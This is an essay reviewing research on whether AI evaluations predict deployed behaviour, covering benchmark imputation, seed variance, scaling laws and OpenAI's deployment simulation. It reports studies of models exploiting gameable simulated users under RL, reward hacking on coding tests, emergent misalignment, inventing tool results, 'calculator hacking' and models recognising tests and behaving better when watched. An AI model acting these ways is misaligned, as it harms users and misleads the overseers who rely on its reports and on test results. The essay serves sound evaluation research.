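Benchmarks offer far more data for such tests than most deployment settings do. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the cells in this table have a score. Their method, BenchPress, fills in the others with the formula

score = overall average + model effect + benchmark effect + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

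where each model has its own two numbers u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark its own v₁ and v₂. The two products are a restricted form of interaction between model and benchmark. For scores in percent, the calculation uses log-odds. When the researchers hid a random half of each model's known scores, the median error of the predictions was 4.6 points.

That test resembles hiding random trials, since the table also contains later models and half of the target model's own scores. The researchers therefore ran a stricter one on 27 newly released models. They fitted the method only on models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest:

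| Scores revealed | Reported median error | Rough estimate for hidden scores only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 points | 9.6 points |
| 5 | 4.8 points | 6.2 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points | 5.4 points |

We added the last column to correct for Zeng and Papailiopoulos counting each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 30 published scores and ten are revealed, a third of the errors are zero, and the median of all 30 errors is only the lower quartile of the other 20. Our estimates assume 30 published scores and normally distributed errors. Under these assumptions, revealing more scores improves the predictions, but most of the improvement comes from the first five.

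The researchers also searched for the most informative benchmarks and found a set of five that reproduces the whole table with a median error of 3.93 points. They warn that this is not a transfer result, because they chose the five using the same scores they then predicted.

Information about the hidden scores can also leak in through the predictor. GPT-5.5 predicted hidden scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 points when it was not. The names may have let it recall published results.

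BenchPress can save a developer from running another maths benchmark, but its accuracy doesn't establish that benchmark scores predict behaviour in use. The method needs other models' results on a benchmark before it can estimate that benchmark's effect and its v₁ and v₂, so it can't make predictions for a hospital's own workflow where nobody has tested any model. The hidden scores are also ones that somebody chose to publish, about four in five of them from the model's own maker. They mostly measure the same general ability. Every benchmark in the table contributes in the same direction to the main factor, and the models with the highest values on it are the most capable. An outcome that depends on how patients describe their symptoms, or on whether a model exceeds its instructions, may be only weakly related to that factor. The scores also come from a mixture of harnesses and settings,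 so the method predicts what a developer would probably publish rather than what a particular customer would see.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe a method that could reach a task without any earlier results. A language model rates each task according to a written scale, so nobody has to test other models on it first. The researchers rated four tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. For each task, the rating gives an interval from b₁ to b₂ in which a system's tendency θ should lie. Before a correction that sets the highest probability to 1, the chance of success is proportional to

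1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b₁))) · 1/(1 + exp(−a(b₂ − θ)))

where a determines how sharply success falls off outside the interval. Suppose a model that prefers red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly.

The researchers estimated θ on one benchmark and successfully predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. The predictions improved when they also took the models' capabilities into account. This result is more favourable than the portability study's, but the researchers had deliberately pushed the models towards one tendency or the other and used easy questions designed to reveal it. The prediction also relies on the invariance assumption that θ stays the same in the new task, but in the portability study,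 how much money a model gave away depended partly on the accompanying story. Testing whether such estimates hold in deployment requires outcomes from real use. A later section describes forecasts that developers have checked against real traffic.

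## Do findings hold under a different training regime?

Testing a model with a new system prompt takes minutes, but testing a new reward or dataset means training another model. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled the records of 2,653 experiments, most on training methods. The experiments used 171,862 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, an average of 65 hours each. One group of experiments applied reinforcement learning, in which training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to a coding model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Those experiments used 407 hours each, and commercial models are usually much larger.

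Evaluators therefore tend to have many trials from very few training runs, often just one. The sample size for a claim about a training regime is the number of runs, just as the sample size for a claim about scaffolds in general was the number of scaffolds.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) compared two training regimes, treating each run as one data point. They did five runs of one regime and four of the other, and gave each finished model a misalignment score. The scores did not overlap, ranging from 0.25 to 0.36 under one regime and from 0.37 to 0.55 under the other. Nine runs can be divided into groups of five and four in 126 ways, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008, the lowest possible with this split.

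### The same training with another seed

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented how much can depend on the seed. The researchers trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the seed. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data but differed on *stress tests*, which change the inputs in ways that matter in practice. In all four areas, the outcome was *underspecified*, meaning that many different solutions satisfied the training data and the ordinary test equally well.

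The stress tests affected some models more than others. A developer therefore can't correct the ordinary score by subtracting a fixed penalty, or use that score to choose the run that will hold up best. A stress-test result for one run may not apply to the next run of the same recipe, so evaluators have to repeat the test after retraining.

Recent work on language models also finds differences between seeds. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on 25 datasets, using three seeds for each. For some datasets, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points on most tasks. If runs of the same recipe vary by that much and answer about half of a benchmark's 10,000 questions correctly, two runs that differ only in their seed will score more than 1.4 points apart about 62% of the time. An analyst who allows only for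 the choice of questions would call any gap that large significant. Even with three runs of each recipe, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two recipes is 3.2 points.

Three runs are also too few to measure how much results vary. If results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. Misbehaviour may vary more than benchmark accuracy. Under one of Jose and Stastny's regimes, the worst run had a misalignment score about 50% higher than the best.

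### Extrapolating from small runs

Developers often extrapolate along a quantity, such as the number of parameters or the amount of training data. They train a series of small models, fit a curve and read off a prediction for a large one. Such curves, called *scaling laws*, usually describe a language model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard formula, which can be written as

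loss = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of data. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from the small runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The formula assumes that parameters and data have additive effects on the loss.

Small errors grow when researchers extend such a curve. Suppose three runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation end with losses of 4.000, 3.416 and 3.002. A simpler formula, loss = E + A/Cᵃ, where C is the amount of computation, fits these runs exactly and predicts a loss of 2.50 for a run with 10,000 units. If another seed had given 3.022 in the third run, the prediction would have been 2.58, a change nearly four times as large as the 0.02 change in that run.

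Results from small models can also be misleading because small models are harder to tune. *Hyperparameters* are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly. It was accurate only with 256.

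Their measurements suggest why. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore include at least one good combination 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% of the time for the larger one. A researcher who makes four tries at every size will mistake part of this difference in tuning for an effect of size.

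Scores on particular tasks have been harder to predict than loss. Loss is an average over the probabilities a model gives to a large amount of text, so it tends to change smoothly. A multiple-choice answer is correct only when the model gives the right option a higher probability than any wrong one. If the most likely wrong option stays at 35%, raising the right one from 10% to 30% doesn't change the score, but raising it to 36% earns full credit.

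*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how loss relates to task performance. A linear trend fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by assuming that models with equal loss have equal capabilities. A 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues bases this assumption on earlier evidence, but that evidence applies only when the pretraining data stays the same, so it doesn't cover a developer who is choosing between datasets.

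### Choosing between datasets

A developer choosing between two datasets may need to know only which one will produce the better large model. Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small training runs predict this. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes and three seeds. In about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, the dataset that gave better results at 150 million parameters also did so at 1 billion, whereas guessing would pick the better dataset 50% of the time. A run at the smaller size needs about 2% of the computation of a run at the larger size.

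Eight methods that fitted curves through results from several model sizes did no better than ranking the datasets at one size with the same amount of computation. Ranking at one size assumes only that the datasets keep their order as models grow. The basic curve-fitting method has to estimate seven numbers for each dataset, and an error in any of them can reverse a close comparison.

The accuracy of the rankings depended on the benchmark. Small runs predicted the order well on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but hardly better than guessing on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. For several other benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues improved the predictions by recording the probability a small model gave to the right answer instead of whether it chose that answer. With this measure, small runs using 0.01% of the final run's computation predicted more than 80% of the comparisons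 correctly on five benchmarks.

An accuracy of 80% still leaves about 60 pairs in the wrong order. Some of these are probably near-ties that another seed could reverse. Others may be real reversals, in which one dataset suits small models and the other suits large ones. Lourie and colleagues found a similar interaction in network design. Putting the layers that rescale internal values before each block's main computation worked better as models grew. The 80% also applies to a target of 1 billion parameters, so using it for a commercial model hundreds of times larger is another extrapolation.

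### Eleven models in three training environments

An effect of model size can also reverse when the kind of training changes. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three environments. They used three seeds for each combination of model and environment, for a total of 99 runs.

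Half of the simulated users in each environment were *gameable*, which means that they rewarded replies that pleased them at the time but harmed them later. The other half gave more sensible ratings. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The environments differed in their tasks and in how the model could recognise a gameable user:

- In *Therapy Talk*, the model acts as a therapy chatbot for people with existing problems, such as heavy drinking. Notes in the prompt describe gameable users as insecure or easily influenced.
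- In *Action Advice*, a general chatbot advises people who are considering something harmful for the first time, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. Gameable users reveal themselves only by a tone that seeks approval.
- In *Political QA*, users ask about political topics. Gameable users want the model to agree with them, and their messages sound more entrenched.

The training method, GRPO, had the model write five replies to each message and made the replies with above-average ratings more likely. Each run lasted 300 steps and covered 600 messages. A second language model then scored how strongly each reply encouraged the harmful behaviour or took the user's political side. The main outcome was the largest gap during training between the scores for gameable users and other users. In a check on 150 replies, the second model agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with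 each other.

The table shows Spearman correlations between this outcome and properties of the original models. These correlations compare rankings and run from −1 to 1. A positive number means that models with more of the property tended to exploit gameable users more. Higher benchmark scores mean safer behaviour, so a benchmark that predicted exploitation well would have a strongly negative correlation.

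| Property before training | Therapy Talk | Action Advice | Political QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.84 | +0.81 | +0.72 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
| Sycophancy benchmark | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Discrimination benchmark | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Machiavelli (ethics in text games) | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| BBQ (social bias) | +0.19 | −0.07 | −0.28 |
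| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | −0.11 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Calibration of confidence | +0.44 | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

Larger models exploited gameable users less in Therapy Talk and more in the other two environments. A developer who studied model size only in Therapy Talk would expect the largest model to be the safest in Action Advice, where larger models tended to be worse.

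The reversal between Therapy Talk and Action Advice is fairly secure. When Eshuijs and colleagues left out one model at a time, the correlation with model size stayed between −0.94 and −0.82 in Therapy Talk and between 0.60 and 0.82 in Action Advice. In Political QA, leaving out a model reduced the correlation from 0.72 to between 0.12 and 0.56, so that result is much less reliable. If we treat the 11 models as a random sample, the approximate 95% intervals are −0.96 to −0.47 in Therapy Talk, 0.39 to 0.95 in Action Advice and 0.19 to 0.92 in Political QA. These intervals are probably too narrow, because five of the models belong to one family, Qwen 1.5.

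The Qwen model with 4 billion parameters also shows the risk of extrapolating from the early part of a training run to the rest. In Therapy Talk, its exploitation of gameable users did not increase during the first half of training. Its gap then rose sharply and ended above those of the two smallest models, a change that an evaluator who stopped at step 150 would have missed.

### What caused the reversal

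Therapy Talk and Action Advice are similar tasks, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice in three steps to make it more like Therapy Talk. They first presented the chatbot as a therapist, and the positive correlation between size and exploitation disappeared. They then added notes describing gameable users as vulnerable, which moved the correlation slightly towards the Therapy Talk result, but with a lot of variation. Finally, they drew all the messages from a common pool, so that tone no longer indicated who was gameable. The correlation came close to the one in Therapy Talk only after this last step.

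The researchers conclude that larger models are better at following explicit cues for caution, such as a therapist's role, but also better at noticing and exploiting a user's tone. They think larger models are safer only when the chatbot has the therapist role and the tone cue is removed. The design supports only part of this claim because each version kept the earlier changes. No version removed the tone cue while leaving the chatbot in its general role, so removing the cue might have been enough by itself. Testing every combination of role, notes and tone would have required eight versions instead of four.

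A separate experiment suggests that size alone did not protect the larger models in Therapy Talk. Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models that had not been through chat and safety training. Both exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, whereas chat models of the same size exploited them little or not at all. The researchers propose that GRPO can reinforce only replies that the model already writes, so if safety training makes harmful replies rare enough, the model has few chances to be rewarded for them.

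The study used simulated users, one training algorithm and models released in 2023 and 2024. The reward ratings also depended on the model that gave them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the same replies, only 12% of its ratings were within one point of the originals. The correlations might differ with human users or current models, but the experiment refutes a general rule that larger models are safer, or less safe, under reinforcement learning.

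### Tests before training

The benchmarks in the table mostly predicted the effects of reinforcement learning poorly. The sycophancy benchmark predicted well in Action Advice, where exploitation depended on working out what the user wanted to hear, but not in Therapy Talk. The discrimination benchmark had significant correlations in two environments, but in opposite directions. Only these three of the 21 benchmark correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. However, with 11 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.62 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderately useful benchmark.

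Eshuijs and colleagues generated 100 samples from each model in each environment before training. Larger models showed somewhat less exploitation in all three environments, but none of the correlations, which ranged from −0.54 to −0.43, was significant. An evaluator relying on these samples would also have had no reason to expect size to have opposite effects after training.

Asking a model about its attitudes can be misleading too. Jose and Stastny wanted to prevent a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks from becoming misaligned more generally. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present cheating on these tasks as acceptable because it helps developers find faults in their tests. Afterwards, the model described cheating more favourably, defended that view in debates and approved of its own cheating. If it no longer connected cheating with bad behaviour,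 learning to cheat should have caused less general misalignment.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that the model could pass by cheating. These were the nine runs compared earlier. The four with the higher misalignment scores started from the model trained on the documents, and the other five started from the ordinary model. The documents had made the outcome worse, although every test of the model's stated attitude had suggested that they worked. A sentence in the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misalignment.

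In another experiment, documents linking cheating with particular ethical views did lead models to adopt those views after the models learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents create new associations more predictably than they override existing ones.

### Distance from the training data

Misalignment can also spread after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. When the examples are harmful in one narrow way, such as containing insecure code, the model may start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which prompts would produce it.

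Researchers recorded each model's activations before fine-tuning, which are the numbers its layers compute as it reads a prompt. They averaged the activations for the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harmfulness. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data tended to produce more harmful answers, and the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73.

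That correlation overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If r is the correlation for single prompts and they scatter independently around a straight line, the correlation between averages of 20 is about

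r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/20)

A correlation of −0.73 between group averages then corresponds to only about −0.23 between single prompts. The researchers also chose which layer to report in each case after seeing which had the strongest correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern.

Distance did not reliably predict how harmful answers would be when a question's wording changed but its meaning did not. Li and colleagues added random tokens (words or word fragments) to the end of eight questions, and the harmfulness of the answers changed greatly. For these changes and for paraphrases, the correlation between distance and harmfulness ranged from −0.23 to +0.07. They also fitted a direction in the activations to harmfulness scores, which predicted harmfulness better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. But fitting it required answers from the fine-tuned model, so it cannot be used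 to predict harmfulness before training.

The study held out prompts, and each correlation compares prompts given to the same fine-tuned model. The results therefore help evaluators decide where to look for misbehaviour in a model, but are less useful for predicting how much misbehaviour a new dataset would cause. That amount seems to depend on the form of the data. When the researchers rewrote medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average across the datasets and models they tried.

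In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on harmful examples from one of the 12 combinations and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. A company that fine-tunes a model to give medical advice should therefore test it on financial advice as well as on medical summaries.

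The researchers held out 11 cells each time, but they used this design to describe how misalignment spread and did not test a formula on new cells. In a separate set of six artificial tasks, misalignment spread further from tasks the model had learned well, though six points are few for a general rule. By contrast, fine-tuning on good examples from almost any cell removed most of the misalignment, so the task used to fix it did not have to match the task that caused it.

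### Which training tasks transfer

Training can damage abilities as well as safety. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning in one of four environments and tested it in all of them. ALFWorld consists of household chores, WebShop of online shopping, Sokoban of puzzles about pushing boxes, and SciWorld of laboratory tasks. The table gives success rates averaged over three seeds, all starting from the same model:

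| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Training in one environment lowered success in every other one, by an average of 2.2 points after training in SciWorld and 6.7 points after training in ALFWorld. Similarity between tasks does not explain the differences. SciWorld is the environment most similar to ALFWorld, but training in ALFWorld lowered success in SciWorld more than training on box puzzles did.

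Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the training environments that could explain the ranking, and settled on the amount of text describing each situation and the number of steps in a task. With only four environments, a property can easily match the ranking by chance. An irrelevant property has a 1 in 12 chance of putting the environments in exactly the right order or its reverse, and combining two properties makes a match more likely. The researchers call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

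The researchers then tested one of the properties by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions during training. Compared with training without these details, average success in the other environments was 7% higher after training in ALFWorld, 33% higher after WebShop and 6% higher after Sokoban. This is stronger evidence than the original ranking because the researchers changed the property themselves. But they tested the idea in the same four environments it came from, so it is unknown whether it holds in others.

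The damage also depended on earlier training. The starting model in the table had already learned from examples of every environment except Sokoban. Training it on Sokoban reduced its success in WebShop from 38.3% to 34.0%. The same training reduced success from 34.4% to 15.0% in a model that hadn't learned from those examples. A developer can't assume that a training stage will have the same effect on a model whose earlier training was different.

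### Holding out whole training regimes

The strictest test is to predict the results of a training regime without using any results from it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts this with small agents that learn to reach objects of different colours and shapes in mazes. The researchers trained an agent to pursue one object, or first one and then another, and later made it choose between two objects. An agent trained to pursue red diamonds, for example, often went for other red objects.

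With 24 combinations of colour and shape, there are 276 possible pairs. The researchers summarised an agent's choices by giving each combination a value v and assuming that

P(agent chooses i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vᵢ − vⱼ)))

If one object's value is 1 higher than another's, the agent chooses it 73% of the time. The researchers' method, *latent policy gradients*, predicts how each stage of training changes the 24 values. They fitted it to agents from some training sequences, and it successfully predicted the choices of agents from held-out sequences. Every agent faced the same kind of maze, and a goal was just a colour and a shape. The researchers have not yet shown that the method works for language models.

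Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how 71 changes to a training set-up, such as a different learning-rate schedule, would affect the results for small language models with 100 to 190 million parameters. They gave it a description of the set-up but none of its results. In one version, it also received 244 records from four other set-ups, from which the researchers had removed near-duplicates of the 71 changes.

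Across five target set-ups, the average correlation between the language model's predicted rankings and the actual rankings was 0.63 without records of past runs and 0.73 with them. The average error in its predicted effect sizes fell by only about 7% with the records, and in one set-up it increased. As with the choice between datasets, past runs were more useful for ranking the options than for predicting exact results. Two standard statistical methods given the same records had average correlations of only 0.36 and 0.25, worse than the language model without any records.

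One of these methods predicts a change's effect from the most similar changes in the records. In other set-ups, changes involving Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's parameters, had mostly improved results. The method therefore predicted that a variant of Muon would improve results in a set-up called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made results worse by 0.036. Claude, which had read the description of Nanochat but none of the records, predicted that results would worsen by 0.035.

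## How well do tests before release predict behaviour in use?

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it on benchmark questions, invented scenarios and prompts that earlier models handled badly. Good results on these tests may not carry over to use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. A model's failure rate on prompts chosen for their difficulty also doesn't indicate how often ordinary users will see a failure.

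Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a more direct method on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They were forecasting the behaviour of their own employer's models, using private records that outsiders can't check. But they published their hypotheses and scoring rules in advance and reported the results that went against them.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

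The method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Pick a user's message at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep the conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and add any to a list.
4. Have another language model grade every reply for each behaviour on the list. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast for it.
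5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

A random sample of past conversations contains each kind of case in the right proportion, so testers don't have to choose features to reweight by. Predicting from the sample still assumes that people will bring the same sorts of conversation to the new model as to the old one, and that the model behaves the same way in the test software as in the product.

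The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. The researchers analysed earlier releases after the fact, but for GPT-5.4 they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the test software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

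They compared the method with two alternatives. The first was OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of messages from real use that had led earlier models to misbehave, which covers nine of the categories. The second was to assume that each behaviour would be as common in the new model as in the last one.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. Three of those five concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any difficult prompt, so the prompts could not indicate a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult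 prompts in 7. Nine of the 13 cases come from the retrospective analyses.

Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale across 60 combinations of category and release. This is weaker evidence of accurate prediction than it would otherwise be, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, we can use the published rates of its 20 categories to calculate a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changes. Both have a typical error of about a factor of 1.5.

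The table gives three forecasts that went well and three that went badly, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
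| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. This behaviour was 21 times as frequent as predicted. Assuming no change in its frequency would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

The main preregistered test asked whether simulation beats the no-change assumption over all 20 categories. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability p, and graders find it in K of N real replies, its score is

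−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better, and forecasting the true rate gives the lowest score on average. Simulation scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). A few common behaviours largely determine this average. The forecast for false facts was wrong by a factor of only 2.5, but it worsened the average more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking did, because false facts were nine times as common. Without the false-facts category, simulation would have had the better average score.

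Simulation had a smaller error than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Grouping the categories this way favours simulation, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

Simulation did better than the difficult prompts, with a lower average score over the nine categories the prompts cover (p = 0.047). But the researchers do not count this result as confirmatory, because they had corrected an error in the calculation for the prompts after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, were not significantly better than either alternative.

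The method predicted the direction of a change better than the rate itself, partly because a directional forecast compares the simulated rates of two models. If the test software halves the rate of harassment in both, the comparison still gives the right direction. As with the revised system prompt earlier, predicting a change requires weaker assumptions than predicting a level.

### Changed conversations or an unfaithful test

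A forecast can be wrong because people use the new model differently or because the test software does not reproduce the product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations that people had started with GPT-5.4 itself. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and R the real rate. Then

R/F = (S/F) · (R/S)

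The model and software are the same in F and S, so S/F measures the effect of the changed conversations. The conversations come from the same period in S and R, so R/S measures the effect of the test software. If F is 10 cases per 100,000, S is 20 and R is 60, the changed conversations contribute a factor of 2 and the software a factor of 3. If R were 10 instead, the factors would be 2 and 1/2, so the two errors would cancel out and the forecast would be exactly right.

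The software caused most of the largest errors. If the tests had copied the product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the software must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with a different pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT users, and say they have since fixed this.

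A developer needs conversations with the new model to calculate S, so S comes too late for the release decision. But the developer can run the current model on its own recent conversations at any time and compare the result with its known rates. A large gap would suggest a problem with the software before anyone relies on it for a new model.

Recent conversations may also be a better starting point than a sample spanning several months. For a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. But OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts during those months, so part of this variation may not come from users.

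### Conversations outside the sample

The main study excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and companies that use the models through OpenAI's API. It also excludes conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so the study misses problems that might have arisen later from the user's reaction. In preliminary experiments, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

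The same language model graded the simulated and the real replies. If it overlooks some kind of deception, neither rate will include it, and the forecast will still look accurate.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model repeating a past task on live systems might delete files or leak data. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated one for real in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A different judge might detect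 differences that this one missed.

*Continuation audits* are a related method in which the test continues a real agent session. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) also checks realism by comparing the tests with real sessions. A third of the real sessions used for comparison contain misbehaviour, so that a judge cannot identify the test from misbehaviour alone.

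Old conversations also contain none of the uses that only a new model makes possible, which is a failure of overlap. OpenAI encountered this problem when testing a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's deployment evaluations had not captured, according to an OpenAI statement in thezvi's newsletter. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents, and it reports that improving performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. Developers can build such tests only after something has gone wrong, so limited, monitored use served here as a further stage of testing.

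The method also does not reliably find behaviour that is too rare to appear in the sample. An automated search of simulated replies might have revealed calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But this is a single retrospective success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Outsiders can make weaker forecasts with public data. Williams and colleagues ran three models on 100,000 conversations each from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When comparing two models, they were right 63.9% of the time about which would misbehave more. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so forecasts based on it may work less well for other companies' products.

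### When a model recognises a test

Testing is itself a condition that a model may be able to tell from real use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, expressed or inferred, that it is being tested. This recognition makes a test misleading only if it changes the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model recognises a share a of test trials as tests and wrongly takes a share b of real tasks for tests. Let m₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it believes it is in a test, and m₀ its rate otherwise. Then

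rate in testing = a · m₁ + (1 − a) · m₀

rate in use = b · m₁ + (1 − b) · m₀

If a model misbehaves equally often whether or not it suspects a test, its ability to recognise tests doesn't distort the results. But suppose it recognises 99% of tests, mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, evaluators can expect 0.1 cases of misbehaviour in 1,000 trials, and the rate in use would be 0.95%. If it misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, they can expect one case, and the rate in use would be 9.5%. They could easily see no misbehaviour in either situation. Almost every further trial would add to their knowledge of how often the model misbehaves when it suspects a test, but they need to know how often it misbehaves when it doesn't.

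Looking only at the trials in which the model doesn't mention being tested is not a reliable way to predict its behaviour in use. The model might have recognised the test without mentioning it, and the trials it takes for real use may differ from the rest in other ways.

### How often models recognise tests

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a complete transcript to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test. They searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how others will oversee or grade the model.

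| Measure | Conventional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the transcript as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| States that it is in an alignment evaluation | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
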